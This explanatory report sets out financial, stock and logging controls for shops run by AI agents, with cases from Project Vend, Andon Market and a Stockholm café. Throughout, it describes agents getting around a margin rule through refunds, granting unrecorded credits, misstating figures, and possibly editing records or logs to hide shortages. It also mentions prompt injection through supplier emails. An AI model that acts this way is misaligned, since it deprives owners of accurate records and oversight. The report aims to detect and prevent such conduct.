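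These checks are deterministic, meaning they apply fixed rules, use no AI model, and give the same answer every time. They do the same work without the risk that a model's reasoning will lead it to allow an unjustified exception. Emett notes that rule-based automation can be more reliable than generative AI for some tasks.

Either kind of software can miss a supplier that appears twice on the shop's list. Emett describes an AI system that overlooked duplicate supplier records when staff entered new suppliers with a local currency format. The system's owner fixed this by converting all currency fields to one format before the check. A small shop could also compare bank account numbers, since a supplier might appear as "Bay Candle Co." on one bill and "Bay Candles" on another but use the same account for both.

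The operator must check separately whether the money is going to the right account. A fraudster may pose as an existing supplier and send the agent new bank details. The three-way match won't stop that payment, because the order, the delivery and the amount are all genuine. Andon Labs' agents accepted a copied Slack profile as proof of identity, so a convincing email might well fool one.

The operator should call the supplier before approving any new payee or change of bank details, using a number from an earlier contract or bill because the one in the request may belong to a fraudster. If the bank then lets the agent prepare payments only to approved accounts, an agent that believes the fraudster still cannot send the money.

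Incoming payments need similar protection. The operator can create the shop's payment links and fix the bank account behind them, so that customers who use a link pay the right account even if the agent has the wrong account details. The agent could still give customers a wrong account in a chat, so the shop should tell them to pay only through the link.

### Cut-off at the end of the month

Bookkeepers also have to record each event in the right month, even if the money moves later, which they call cut-off. Suppose the candles arrive on June 29, the supplier's $400 invoice arrives on July 3, and the agent pays it on July 10. An agent that records purchases only when it pays for them would leave the candles out of June's ledger. June's cash figure would be correct and would match the bank's record, but an operator relying on that ledger would not see that the shop already owed the supplier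 $400.

To test the cut-off, the operator takes the clerk's record of the last few deliveries in June and the first few in July, and checks that the ledger records each one in the right month. Sales need a similar check, particularly if the agent collects money before it orders the goods, as Claudius did in Anthropic's second phase. If a customer pays $50 on June 30 for something that arrives on July 8, the shop has the cash in June but still owes the customer the item, so the $50 counts as a sale in July.

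A cost is easy to miss when its bill hasn't arrived. In an example from Emett, an AI system estimated each month's expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system failed to record the monthly cost. The accounting team noticed only when it compared costs at the end of the month. The mistake delayed that month's accounts and contributed to a correction the next month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns. For a small shop, it could be enough to keep a list of regular bills, such as rent, electricity and the cost of running the AI model, and ask about any that are missing.

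### Dividing the work around an agent

GAO's version of segregation of duties also separates reviewing a transaction from approving it, recording it and handling the goods. A small shop may not have enough people for that, especially if an agent already does most of these jobs. GAO allows other controls in that case. Kevin Hyams, an accountant quoted in the Journal of Accountancy, suggests reconciliations, reviews of the audit trail and close supervision by management.

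The operator can still achieve a lot by limiting what the agent has permission to do. One workable division for a shop with an owner and a clerk would be:

| Task | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Chooses the goods and drafts the order | The operator approves new suppliers |
| Receiving | Reads the clerk's count | The clerk counts the goods and records the number |
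| Paying | Prepares the payment | The operator checks the documents and releases the money |
| Recording | Enters sales and purchases | The operator approves corrections to past months |
| Reconciling | Suggests explanations for differences | The operator checks them against outside records |

For this to work, the agent needs its own login for each system, with only the permissions it needs. If the operator and the agent share a bank password, the agent can release its own payments, and the bank's records won't show which of them did it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a consumer credit business that used agents to check customers' identities. The agents' accounts had far more permission than any single task required, because the company's systems had no process for setting narrower limits. Reviews of access rights then found permissions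 that no job role could justify. This is one practitioner account from a much larger business, but a shop owner who gives the agent the main login because it is quicker makes the same mistake. The owner should list the agent's permissions now and then and remove any it doesn't need.

The bank should send transactions straight to the bookkeeping software through a read-only feed, and the agent must not be able to delete or change them there. If the agent downloads the statement and uploads a copy, the operator is comparing one of the agent's files with another. The bank, the payment processor and the suppliers should also email the operator directly, because an agent that runs the shop's inbox could delete a notice about a failed payment.

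Requiring a person to release payments is the strongest of these measures because it can stop a bad payment before the money leaves. The agent can fill in the supplier and the amount, but the operator completes the payment from a separate login or device. Anthropic kept this step in both phases of its office shop. Because manual release slows payments down, the operator could limit it to larger payments and those to unfamiliar suppliers, and let the rest go through automatically. GAO allows automated approval of lower-risk payments, with people reviewing any problems the system flags.

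Approval is a much weaker control if the operator reads only the agent's summary. If the operator never refuses a payment, the agent may be excellent, or the operator may not be checking. Emett distinguishes between a manager who approves AI-matched entries using only the AI's output and one who repeats some or all of the matching. The first manager is relying on the AI, so the business needs stronger evidence that the AI works. In the shop, the operator should open the supplier's invoice and the clerk's count, at least for large or unusual payments.

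Dividing duties also fails if the people involved work together, a risk that GAO acknowledges. An agent may be easy to draw into a fraud, even with nothing to gain. A dishonest clerk could confirm a delivery that never came and ask the agent to pay for it, and the agent might accept the clerk's confirmation. The operator would see a matching order, delivery record and invoice. A call to the supplier would catch the fraud unless the supplier was part of it.

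The University of Wisconsin checklist also recommends that owners periodically review payments and their supporting documents, partly because employees who know that someone is checking are less likely to steal. The threat of review probably does little to stop an agent from forgetting what it ordered last week, so the operator has to do the reviews and can't rely on deterrence.

### Bad purchases with good records

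Suppose $600 of the month's $1,800 in purchases went on 60 candles in a scent nobody wants. The operator approved the payment and, as with the eggs at the Stockholm café, the paperwork is genuine and the goods are on the shelf. The purchase would pass the tests for duplicates, payees and cut-off, but it could cost the shop more than twice as much as the wrong account and the duplicate payment combined.

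COSO acknowledges that internal control "cannot prevent bad judgment or decisions". It also points out that some decisions look poor only later, and the candles might have sold well. The operator could have refused the payment, but nothing in the order, the count or the invoice was a reason to do so. To find one, someone would have had to know how many candles were already on the shelf and how slowly they were selling.

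## The case for ordinary controls over stock and profit

A stock record can give an operator a reason to refuse a purchase. If the record shows that the shop has 30 candles in one scent and sold two last month, the operator can refuse to buy 60 more. But the record has to be right. In an agent-run shop the agent often keeps the record, and the only way to check it is to count the goods.

### Comparing the record with the shelf

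The perpetual inventory record should follow a simple rule, with every item valued at what the shop paid for it:

opening stock + goods received − goods sold = stock on the shelf

The example shop began the month with $1,000 of stock. The agent recorded $1,800 of goods received, and the goods it recorded as sold had cost $1,700, so $1,100 should be left. After closing on the last day of the month, the clerk counts everything and finds $920, so $180 of goods is missing.

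The operator first checks the clerk's delivery notes, which show that one box was six candles short. The agent had marked the whole order as received, but $60 of it never reached the shop. The agent's messages with customers explain another $70, because it told several of them to keep an item for free and never recorded the gifts. Nobody can explain the last $50. It could be theft or breakage, but the clerk may have missed a box, so someone else should recount those items first.

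A shop without a running record can still calculate its cost of goods sold by adding purchases to opening stock and subtracting the count. Here that gives $1,880 instead of $1,700. The extra $180 is the missing stock, but the operator could not tell it apart from goods that customers bought.

The agent must not be able to change the stock record around the time of the count. If it lowered the record to $920 to match the clerk's figure, the shortage would disappear without anyone explaining it. The operator should save a copy of the record before the count and approve each correction afterwards. GAO's *Executive Guide* (2002), a study of stock counts at 12 sites belonging to seven large companies, found that managers approved corrections at every site, and that larger corrections went to more senior managers.

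### Blind counts and cycle counts

At 10 of the 12 sites, people counted blind, without seeing the recorded quantity. GAO gives the example of a box that holds 20 items but is recorded as one. A counter who sees the "1" may also write down one. The two sites that did show the quantity used counters whose only warehouse job was counting. In a small shop, the clerk who shelves the goods usually counts them too, so there is more reason to count blind.

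An agent can easily spoil a blind count by asking the clerk to confirm that there are 39 candles on the shelf. The operator should give the clerk a list of items without quantities and protect the clerk's figures from the agent, as with deliveries.

GAO chose the companies in its guide, including Boeing and FedEx, because experts already admired how they managed inventory. The guide has no comparison group of worse-run companies, so it can't show how much accuracy a blind count adds. Still, a shop can hide the recorded quantities from the person counting at almost no cost.

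Nine of the sites also picked items off the floor and looked for them in the record. This catches goods that arrived without the agent recording them, and it can also catch goods that don't belong to the shop. Luna arranged for Andon Market to sell local artists' work on consignment, which means that the artist owns each piece until a customer buys it. If the clerk in the example counted $100 of consigned prints as the shop's own stock, the count would rise to $1,020 and hide more than half of the shortage. *Ten Steps to Optimize Your Year-End Inventory Counts*, a guide from the accounting firm HCVT, recommends keeping such goods separate.

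A shop usually has to close for a full count. The alternative is a cycle count, in which somebody counts part of the stock every day or week until they have covered all of it. One electronics factory in GAO's guide ranked its items by value and turnover, then counted the top tenth four times a year and the bottom 40% once. A clerk in a boutique could count ten items each morning before opening.

Retailers have several ways to choose which items to count. *Evaluating Count Prioritization Procedures for Improving Inventory Accuracy in Retail Stores* tested rules like those used by dm, a German drugstore chain, which rank items by the days since their last count, the recorded stock or the sales forecast. It also tested statistical models of how errors build up in a stock record. One of these models performed about as well as the best method on every measure, including the number of errors found.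 A small shop can manage with a simple rule, as long as the agent doesn't choose the items. The operator could pick some at random, then add the most expensive ones and any whose record the agent recently corrected.

Frequent counts also make errors easier to explain. Most of the sites in GAO's guide finished investigating a difference by the end of the next day, because causes get harder to trace over time. If the clerk had checked the candle record against the shelf the morning after the delivery, the operator would have been looking for six candles from one box. By the end of the month, they were part of a $180 gap with several causes.

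Shortages and surpluses can cancel out, as cash errors can, so the operator should total them separately. A useful score is the number of items whose record matches the count, divided by the number of items counted. Experts cited by GAO recommend aiming for at least 95%.

### Spoiled food and stock that won't sell for its cost

A café also has to subtract the food its staff threw away. But an agent that focuses on cutting waste can do more harm than the waste itself. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese account of the Stockholm café, its agent, Mona, stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether when pastries went unsold in the summer. By November, the only food on the counter was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Waste had presumably fallen close to zero, but lunchtime customers were walking out.

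Some waste is worth paying for. If a bun costs $1 and sells for $4, ordering one more makes money on average whenever the chance of selling it is above 25%. A café that follows this rule will throw away buns on many days and still earn more than one that never has any left over. An operator should therefore read the waste record together with the staff's notes on what ran out.

Goods that keep for years can also lose value. Bookkeepers value stock at its cost or at what the shop can expect to get for it after selling expenses, whichever is lower. Suppose the 60 unwanted candles, which cost $10 each, will sell for only $6 each. As soon as this becomes clear, the bookkeeper takes $4 off the value of each candle and records a $240 loss, without waiting for a clearance sale.

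HCVT recommends marking slow-moving, obsolete and damaged items before the count, so that whoever values the stock knows which ones to question. The agent that bought the candles shouldn't decide what they are worth. The operator could offer a few at a lower price and see whether anyone buys them.

### What the shop really earned

The agent's books show $2,600 of sales and $1,700 for the cost of goods sold, which leaves a gross profit of $900. The shop also had $600 of running costs, which it will pay next month: $250 for kiosk rent, $220 for ten hours of the clerk's time and $130 for the AI model. The agent therefore reports a profit of $300. The operator then deducts everything found in the comparisons and the count.

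| Item | Amount | Profit or loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit in the agent's books | $900 | $900 |
| Running costs | −$600 | $300 |
| Sales paid into the wrong account | −$130 | $170 |
| Duplicate payment to a supplier | −$120 | $50 |
| Missing stock | −$180 | −$130 |
| Goodwill store credit | −$250 | −$380 |

The shop loses $380 if it recovers nothing. If it gets back the $130, the $120 and the $60 for the candles that never arrived, the loss falls to $70. The table leaves out the $240 write-down on the unwanted candles, which would raise the $380 loss to $620.

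An owner who watched only the cash would not have known about the loss. Counting payouts in transit, the shop's cash rose from $2,000 to $2,550 during the month because the shop hadn't yet paid its $600 of running costs, its customers hadn't spent their $250 of credit, and its stock had fallen by $80.

The agent gave the $250 of credit to customers who complained and never entered it in the ledger. The bookkeeper should record a $250 reduction in sales and a $250 store-credit liability. When a customer buys credit instead, the shop receives cash in exchange for the debt. The Happy Hour credits created a very large debt and brought in at most $1,000 of cash.

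Recording goodwill credit at face value is cautious. The shop's goods cost it about 65% of their selling price, so the $250 of credit would cost the shop about $163 if customers spent all of it, and less if some never used theirs. But recording only $163 would understate what customers can demand, and the agent might let them spend the credit on goods with hardly any margin.

### Profit on each sale

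Monthly totals don't show which sales lost money. For that, the operator needs the margin on each one:

margin per sale = list price − discounts − refunds − goodwill credit − cost of the goods − payment fees − delivery

The formula deducts goodwill credit from profit when the agent grants it. When the customer later spends the credit, the operator treats the purchase as an ordinary sale so that the credit doesn't reduce profit twice.

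Luna told Sherwood News that Andon Market bought a tungsten cube for $162 and sold it for $225, a margin of $63, or 28%. Suppose a customer talks Luna into a 10% discount, the card fee is $6 and the shop pays $15 for delivery. The margin drops to $19.50. If the cube arrives late and Luna apologizes with a $20 credit, the shop loses 50 cents on the sale. A report that compared only the list price and the purchase cost would still show a $63 margin.

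The operator has to track discounts, refunds, store credits and free items together because an agent can swap one for another. This happened in Project Vend, where discounts fell but refunds and store credits rose. According to Anthropic, the shop's manager agent had banned prices that left a margin below 50%, but a rule about prices doesn't stop an agent from refunding the customer later. Refunds can also cost more than discounts, since the shop gives up the revenue and loses the goods unless the customer returns them. It would be safer to set one limit on the combined value of these concessions, as a share of sales at list price.

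Adding up the margins for each product shows what is worth restocking. Anthropic published the margins on its shops' 15 best-selling products, and only some types of tungsten cube made money. Hats with the business's own name on them sold very cheaply, which an average across the shop would not have shown. Anthropic isn't entirely sure why the hats sold for so little.

A high margin may not help the shop, because customers may not pay the price. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German summary of press reports on Andon Market, says Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. An employee said many of the shop's other goods came from Amazon. If the book did too, and Luna paid about $25 for it, the shop would have made nothing by selling it at the usual price. In that case, Luna's mistake was to buy at retail prices, and raising the price only passed the cost on to the customer.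 The operator should check how many copies sold as well as the margin on each.

### Wages and the AI bill

Wages and the cost of the AI model belong in the shop's accounts even if another company pays them. The model does work that a human manager would otherwise do for a salary, and the clerk does work that the model can't. If the operator of the example shop paid both bills from a personal account and left them out of the shop's accounts, the agent's reported profit would rise from $300 to $650, although the business would be no better off.

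Andon Market's bank balance was too high for the shop to have paid all its own bills. According to etailment, the shop took in about $20,000 in its first five months, and Andon Labs has to pay an AI bill of about the same amount. Bloomberg describes the lease as Andon Labs' commitment too, and five months' rent comes to $37,500.

If Luna's account paid neither bill, the two bills and the fall of nearly $40,000 in its balance come to almost $100,000, before wages. The loss is smaller than that because some of the money went on goods that the shop can still sell, but it could easily be twice the fall in the balance. It would be higher still if SFGate is right that the AI bill far exceeded sales.

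Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna was down $62,000 after four months, which doesn't fit with a fall of less than $40,000 after five months. Somebody may have changed "down to $62,000" to "down $62,000", or the larger figure may include bills that Andon Labs paid. The article doesn't list the costs behind its figure.

The figures for the Stockholm café are no clearer. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reports that Mona spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 while it ran on Google's Gemini. The $29,000 difference is close to how far the balance on the café's wall screen had fallen by June, so it probably represents cash spent, including setup costs. Ynet, like Anthropic in its account of Project Vend, doesn't say whether the costs include the AI bill. That could be a large omission, since Tuutti reported that by November the bill matched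 or exceeded the café's sales on many days.

Even with the most favourable accounting, Andon Market sold too little. Luna told Sherwood News it was aiming for an average margin in the mid-30s. At 35%, the shop would need about $21,400 of sales a month to pay the rent alone, which is more than its total sales over five months. Better bookkeeping could have shown Andon Labs the size of the gap but couldn't have closed it.

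### Warning measures

A full monthly profit calculation is too slow to catch a bad promotion, so the operator also needs to check a few figures more often.

| Measure | Formula | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sales below cost | Number of sales with a negative margin ÷ number of sales | A planned clearance; the cost of a whole case recorded as the cost of one item |
| Days of stock on hand | Stock at cost ÷ average daily cost of goods sold | New products; extra stock for a holiday |
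| Age of stock | Today's date − delivery date, for each item on the shelf | Expensive items that always sell slowly; display pieces |
| Credit outstanding | Opening credit + credit issued − credit spent or cancelled | Gift cards that customers bought before a holiday |
| Weeks of cash left | Cash after paying bills now due ÷ average weekly fall in cash | A large annual bill; one-time setup costs |

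The operator should calculate stock and profit figures in a spreadsheet rather than ask the agent for them. In a message that Anthropic published, Project Vend's manager agent gave a revenue target of $15,000 and current revenue of $2,649.20, but put the gap at $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

Sales below cost are the clearest sign of an operating error. Slow trade reduces the number of sales but doesn't by itself make any of them unprofitable. If the share of loss-making sales rises, the agent is probably pricing badly, giving too much away or missing an increase in a supplier's prices. The measure covers only sales the agent recorded, so it would not have included the $70 of gifts in the example.

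Days of stock on hand can look healthy even when a shop has the wrong stock. The example shop uses up about $57 of stock a day, so its $920 would last 16 days. But $600 of that is the unwanted candles, and the other $320 would last less than six days. The shop has too many candles and is about to run out of nearly everything else, which the operator would see only by calculating the figure for each product. The café's empty pastry case would also have scored very well on this measure.

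When the figure rises, the operator should check whether orders went up or sales went down. If sales are steady and orders have grown, the agent is buying too much, perhaps because it has forgotten an earlier order, as Mona reportedly did. If orders are steady and sales have dropped, slow trade can explain the rise for a few weeks, but after that a competent buyer would have started ordering less.

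The age of the stock can also help show why sales are low. If one scent of candle has been on the shelf for 90 days while everything else sells, the agent chose the wrong scent. If all the stock is getting older, the shop probably has too few customers, although that can be the agent's fault too. Entrepreneur reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to run the shop and forced it to close. Dividing sales by the hours the shop was open would show whether customers stayed away or came when it was closed. The delivery dates should come from the clerk, because the agent could make old stock look new by entering it again as a delivery.

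Goodwill credit grows only when the agent grants it, so a quiet month can't explain an increase. In the example, the $250 is nearly 10% of the month's sales, which is enough to justify asking what the customers were complaining about. The operator should keep goodwill credit separate from credit that customers paid for. A rise in paid credit may just mean that gift cards are popular, though the shop still has to keep enough cash to supply the goods.

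The number of weeks the cash will last shows how long the operator has to fix a problem, but does little to identify the cause. Andon Market's balance fell by nearly $40,000 in about 22 weeks, or roughly $1,800 a week. At that rate, the remaining $60,000 would last about 33 weeks. If the AI bill, about $900 a week, also started coming out of the account, the money would last about 22 weeks.

To find the cause, the operator can compare the fall in cash with the loss recorded in the books. Slow trade reduces both cash and profit. If cash falls by much more than the recorded loss, the agent may be buying stock that isn't selling, paying suppliers twice or sending customers' money to the wrong account. The comparison can also miss a problem, as it would have in the example shop, where unpaid bills and unspent credit kept cash rising.

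## The case for recording every action the agent takes

Warning measures can show an operator that an agent is buying too much, but not why. If Mona bought its 3,000 rubber gloves in six orders of 500, it may have lost track of the earlier orders, or it may have read about them and still misjudged how many gloves a small café uses. The invoices would look the same either way, but the remedies differ, and the wrong one probably won't stop the overbuying. An agent that loses track should have to open the stock record before it buys anything, while one with poor judgement needs a cap on quantities.

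Receipts and bank statements show what the shop paid, but not which instruction, message or faulty note led to the payment. An operator who has only these records can get the money back and leave the cause in place. After Claudius brought back the discount codes it had promised to end, the sales record would have shown the discounts but not the reason for them. Somebody would have had to check whether the promise was still in the text Claudius was reading when it offered the next code.

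An operator who could search a record of the agent's actions would also find promises that aren't in the books yet, such as the onion contract or Mona's 150-person booking.

The operator needs auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, while it is working and afterwards. Receipts alone let them reconstruct only the payments.

### What to record

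An agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that let it read the stock record, send an email or place an order. The log should have an entry for every call, including calls that failed and calls that only read something. In the example shop, the agent spent $600 on 60 candles that nobody wanted. If they were lavender candles, the entry for that order might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the candle order |
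|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | June 12, 9:05 a.m.; fourth entry for this purchase |
| Model version | The exact version of the AI model that made the call |
| Instructions in force | The operator's instructions, version 7 |
| Information read | The agent's note on lavender sales |
| Tool and inputs | Order form: 60 lavender candles at $10 each |
| Result | The supplier accepted the order for $600 |
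| Approval | The operator, at 9:04 a.m., from the agent's summary |
| Shared identifier | P-118, which is also on the ledger entry |

Each entry needs the model version because operators change models, as Andon Labs did with Mona. Without it, nobody could tell which model made a given mistake.

An agent's instructions also change. At the consumer credit business that Guda and colleagues describe, compliance staff dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. Nobody had yet approved the new policy for the agents' use, so the agents kept applying the old one and put these applicants through an unnecessary check. The company's monitoring missed the error, but internal auditors found it. Each time an agent there retrieves a policy, the log records the document, its version and the time, so an auditor can see which rules the agent was following.

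The agent shouldn't write the log itself. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes putting a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program captures each call, passes it on and records what comes back. A signing service rejects any call that arrives by another route.

Most owners won't read thousands of log entries, so they also need a short daily list of the agent's orders, price changes, credits and promises. They can open the full log when something on the list looks wrong.

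### Tracing the candles back

The operator starts from the $600 on the bank statement, finds the matching ledger entry and searches the log for its identifier, P-118. The log shows that the agent read one of its own notes, which listed lavender sales as 54 a month. The supplier sells candles in boxes of 12, so 54 rounds up to five boxes, or 60 candles. The agent never opened the stock record, which would have shown only three sales in the past month. The operator had approved the order based on a summary that called it a restock of a popular scent.

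The next step is to find where the 54 came from. The log shows that the agent wrote the note on June 1, just after reading a sales report. The report listed 54 next to lavender, in a column of dollar amounts. The shop had sold three candles at $18 each, and the agent had apparently misread $54 as 54 candles.

With only the receipt, the operator might have told the agent to stop buying lavender. The log lets the operator make better repairs, such as correcting the note and labelling the column. The operator can also find every other note the agent wrote from that report, any of which may contain the same mistake, and correct them before the agent orders anything else.

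Other causes could have produced the same entry on the bank statement. If someone had emailed the agent pretending to plan a wedding that needed 60 lavender candles, the operator would need a rule about deposits on large orders, and relabelling the report would not help.

### Linking the log to the ledger

Tracing a decision back to the agent's tool calls depends on a shared identifier. Guda and colleagues' company logged its agents' tool calls from the start, and the logs were good enough for fixing software. But the entries didn't include the customer's case number, so an auditor who began with a decision couldn't find the calls behind it. After the company required every call to carry the case number, its internal auditors could reconstruct the whole chain of calls for any case from that number alone.

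The company had to change and retest every tool because none had been designed to accept a case number. The company is also the only source for how well the change worked, since its audit records are confidential. But a shop has far fewer tools to change, and it can avoid most of that work by choosing the identifier before connecting the agent to anything. The purchase number should appear on the order, the clerk's delivery note, the payment, the ledger entry and every related log entry. If a wholesaler's website has no field for it, the agent can put it in the order's delivery notes.

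Guda and colleagues also number the entries within each case, so a jump from entry 3 to entry 5 shows that entry 4 is missing. Looking up a case doesn't take longer as the log grows, because the auditor reads only that case's entries.

A shared identifier also lets the operator reconcile the log with the ledger. An order in the log with no ledger entry may be a purchase the agent failed to record. A card charge with no log entry may have been made by someone else with access to the card, or by an agent that bypassed the recording program.

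### Signed payment authorisations

A log entry that names the operator as the approver doesn't prove that the operator approved anything. If an impostor copies the operator's Slack profile, the log will record the operator's name. A digital signature is much harder to fake. It is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a system of signed approvals. In *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the supplier first signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price. The operator reads it on a screen that no AI model controls and signs two approvals, which AP2 calls mandates. The mandate for the goods goes to the supplier, and the mandate for the payment goes to the companies that handle the money. Both contain a code calculated from the checkout, so nobody can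 attach the payment mandate to a different checkout. The supplier and the payment processor return receipts.

The operator can also sign limits in advance and let the agent buy on its own. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, these limits can cover the suppliers, the items and quantities, the budget and the payment method. The agent signs the final purchase with its own key, and the supplier checks the goods against the limits using fixed rules. If the limit is 40 candles in any mix of two scents, the agent could buy 25 of one and 15 of the other, but the supplier would have to reject an order for 60.

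AP2 also forbids an agent from reusing an advance approval for a second purchase unless the first attempt was rejected. That should prevent some duplicate orders, but the rule as written relies on the agent to follow it, so the operator should still check for two purchases under one approval.

The protocol is still developing. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords, and released version 0.2 at the same time. That version includes changes for purchases made when no person is present. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced the donation on April 28 and is developing AP2 alongside Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's related system for proving what a user authorised. In late August, AP2's documentation still described version 0.2.

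Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, lists what fraud investigators and regulators need to know about such a payment: what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Signed mandates are good evidence on all three, but they establish only that the user consented, not that the purchase was sensible. If the operator had signed a mandate for 60 lavender candles, every signature would be valid and the candles would still be unsold. AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants, and the mistake over the $54 happened at that stage.

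*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) adds that people need to know whether the seller delivered. A payment receipt can't show that, so the clerk still has to count the candles.

Mandates work only where the supplier and the payment companies support them, and a bakery that takes orders by email probably doesn't. For purchases from such a supplier, the operator can approve the payment in the bank's own app. The bank then keeps a record of the approval that the agent can't change, although the record won't list the goods.

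### Making changes to the log visible

An agent with access to its log could delete an embarrassing entry, and so could an employee or an operator in a dispute with a customer. Restricting access helps, but somebody usually still needs access to administer the system. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

Suppose the log has eight entries for the day. A program first calculates a hash of each one, which is a short code that depends on every character. Changing "60 candles" to "6 candles" produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can write a second entry with the same hash as the first. Comparing the lengths of two records can miss a change. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a check of public web addresses in which the hashes of 298 pages changed between visits, but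 the lengths of 294 of those pages stayed the same.

Anyone who can edit an entry may be able to replace its hash as well. The program therefore combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. It joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four, then repeats this to get two and finally one, called the root:

- H12 = hash(H1, H2), and likewise H34, H56 and H78
- H1234 = hash(H12, H34), and likewise H5678
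- root = hash(H1234, H5678)

A change to entry 3 changes H3, H34, H1234 and the root, so one short code now covers the whole day's log.

The program then sends the root to an outside witness, such as the shop's accountant, who keeps it where neither the agent nor the shop can reach it. Someone could still edit entry 3 and rebuild the whole tree, but the new root wouldn't match the accountant's copy.

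Later, the operator may want to show a supplier that entry 3 was in the log that evening. The operator hands over only entry 3 and an inclusion proof, which consists of H4, H12 and H5678, so the supplier never sees the other entries. The supplier hashes entry 3, combines the result with H4, then with H12, then with H5678, and compares the final hash with the accountant's root. For eight entries, the proof contains three hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of *n* entries needs log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, and a log of a million entries needs 20.

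| Layer | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each entry | An edit to that entry | Someone who replaces the hash too |
| Merkle root | Any edit, deletion, insertion or reordering in the day's log | Someone who rebuilds the tree and replaces the root |
| Witness's copy of the root | A tree that someone rebuilt later | Changes made before the witness received the root |
| Inclusion proof | A false claim that an entry was in the log | Events that never got an entry |

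If the program sends the root only in the evening, someone could alter a morning entry that afternoon. Sending it every hour leaves less time for such changes and uses almost no extra resources.

In Gupta's design, the separate service also signs each entry, which exposes a forged one unless the forger has the key. The entries contain hashes of the tool's inputs and results, not the text, and nobody can work out from a hash what the agent ordered, so the operator has to store the text as well. The entries also omit the instructions and notes the agent was using, so they could prove that it ordered 60 candles but wouldn't help explain why.

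### What a genuine log can still get wrong

The log covers only actions that pass through the recording program. Guda and colleagues warn that if an agent can reach a tool another way, their checks may approve a case that broke the rules. For example, a shop's agent with a web browser and a debit card number could buy from almost any website. Ordinary reconciliation against bank records can catch such a purchase, because the bank will list the charge even if the log doesn't.

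An entry can also be genuine but cover only part of what it seems to cover. The web check that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite made 4,734 observations of 3,413 addresses. It excluded 82 addresses because the program might have read only part of the page. For 74 of those, the program had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit. Hashes of those 74 readings would be correct, and a witness could vouch for them, but the readings would contain only the beginning of each page. A shop would have the same problem if its bank feed returned the first 100 transactions and the agent took them for the whole month. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every important record state whether the reading finished, what it was drawn from, and what it leaves out and why.

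A tamper-evident log also preserves the agent's false statements, and it proves only that the agent made them. Guda and colleagues point out that an auditor may be able to reconstruct every step of a wrong decision.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text needs particular caution. The model generates it much as it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that it includes everything that influenced the action. Before ordering the candles, for example, the agent might have written that lavender was popular and stock was low. If it had also read an email from the supplier about a discount ending that day, the email could have prompted the order even if the reasoning never mentioned it.

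Asking the agent to explain its actions afterwards doesn't solve this. Gupta's design requires an agent to explain certain high-risk actions and then signs the explanation. The signature proves that the agent gave the explanation, but the explanation may still be wrong.

Guda and colleagues describe a more useful check, which compares the factors recorded for a decision with those the policy calls for. It can catch an instruction hidden in a customer's document if that instruction leads the agent to a decision the policy wouldn't support, but it finds nothing if the decision still fits the policy. For example, a supplier could hide an instruction in an email that gets the agent to choose its candles over a rival's without exceeding any limit the operator had set. These conclusions come from an analysis of the design, and Guda and colleagues don't measure how often either case occurs.

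The operator can test a suspected cause by running the decision again. The trace showed that the agent had read the note about 54 sales, which doesn't quite prove that the note caused the order. The operator could give the same model version the same instructions and information, but correct the note to three sales and use dummy tools so that no real order goes out. Models don't always give the same answer, so the operator would need perhaps 20 runs with each version of the note. If the agent orders about 60 candles in 18 runs with the original note and in one with the corrected note, the note almost certainly mattered, whatever the written reasoning said. If the agent keeps ordering 60 with the corrected note, the operator should try removing the supplier's email. These tests are possible only if the log holds the model version and the full text the agent read, and the model's provider still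 offers that version.

### Privacy and storage

A complete log of a shop's agent contains customers' messages and addresses, as well as job applications and reasons for dismissal if the agent manages staff. The log can become the most sensitive file in the business. Guda and colleagues' company extracts only the fields an agent needs and replaces personal details with codes before anything reaches the AI model. It keeps the list that links codes to people in a separate, controlled system. The drawback is that people have to handle cases that depend on information outside those fields.

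A shop could use customer numbers in place of names and keep card numbers and passwords out of the log. It can also delete the text of an entry and keep the hash, so that the rest of the Merkle tree can still be verified. Short text, such as a phone number, is easy to recover from its hash by trying every possibility. The program should therefore add random characters to each entry before hashing it, and delete them along with the text.

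A complete log is cheap to store. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and the log keeps 400 kilobytes of text for each, roughly the length of a short novel. That comes to 200 megabytes a day, or 73 gigabytes a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, the operator would pay about $1.50 a month by the end of the year. Storing the whole year's log costs less than paying a clerk $22 for an hour spent tracing one bad order. Photographs and video would raise the bill, so the operator might keep those for only a few weeks.

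### Which record-keeping laws apply

The EU's AI Act sets explicit logging rules only for AI systems whose uses it classes as high-risk. Providers must build these systems to record events automatically, and businesses that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Guda and colleagues report that a July 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes judging whether a person is creditworthy.

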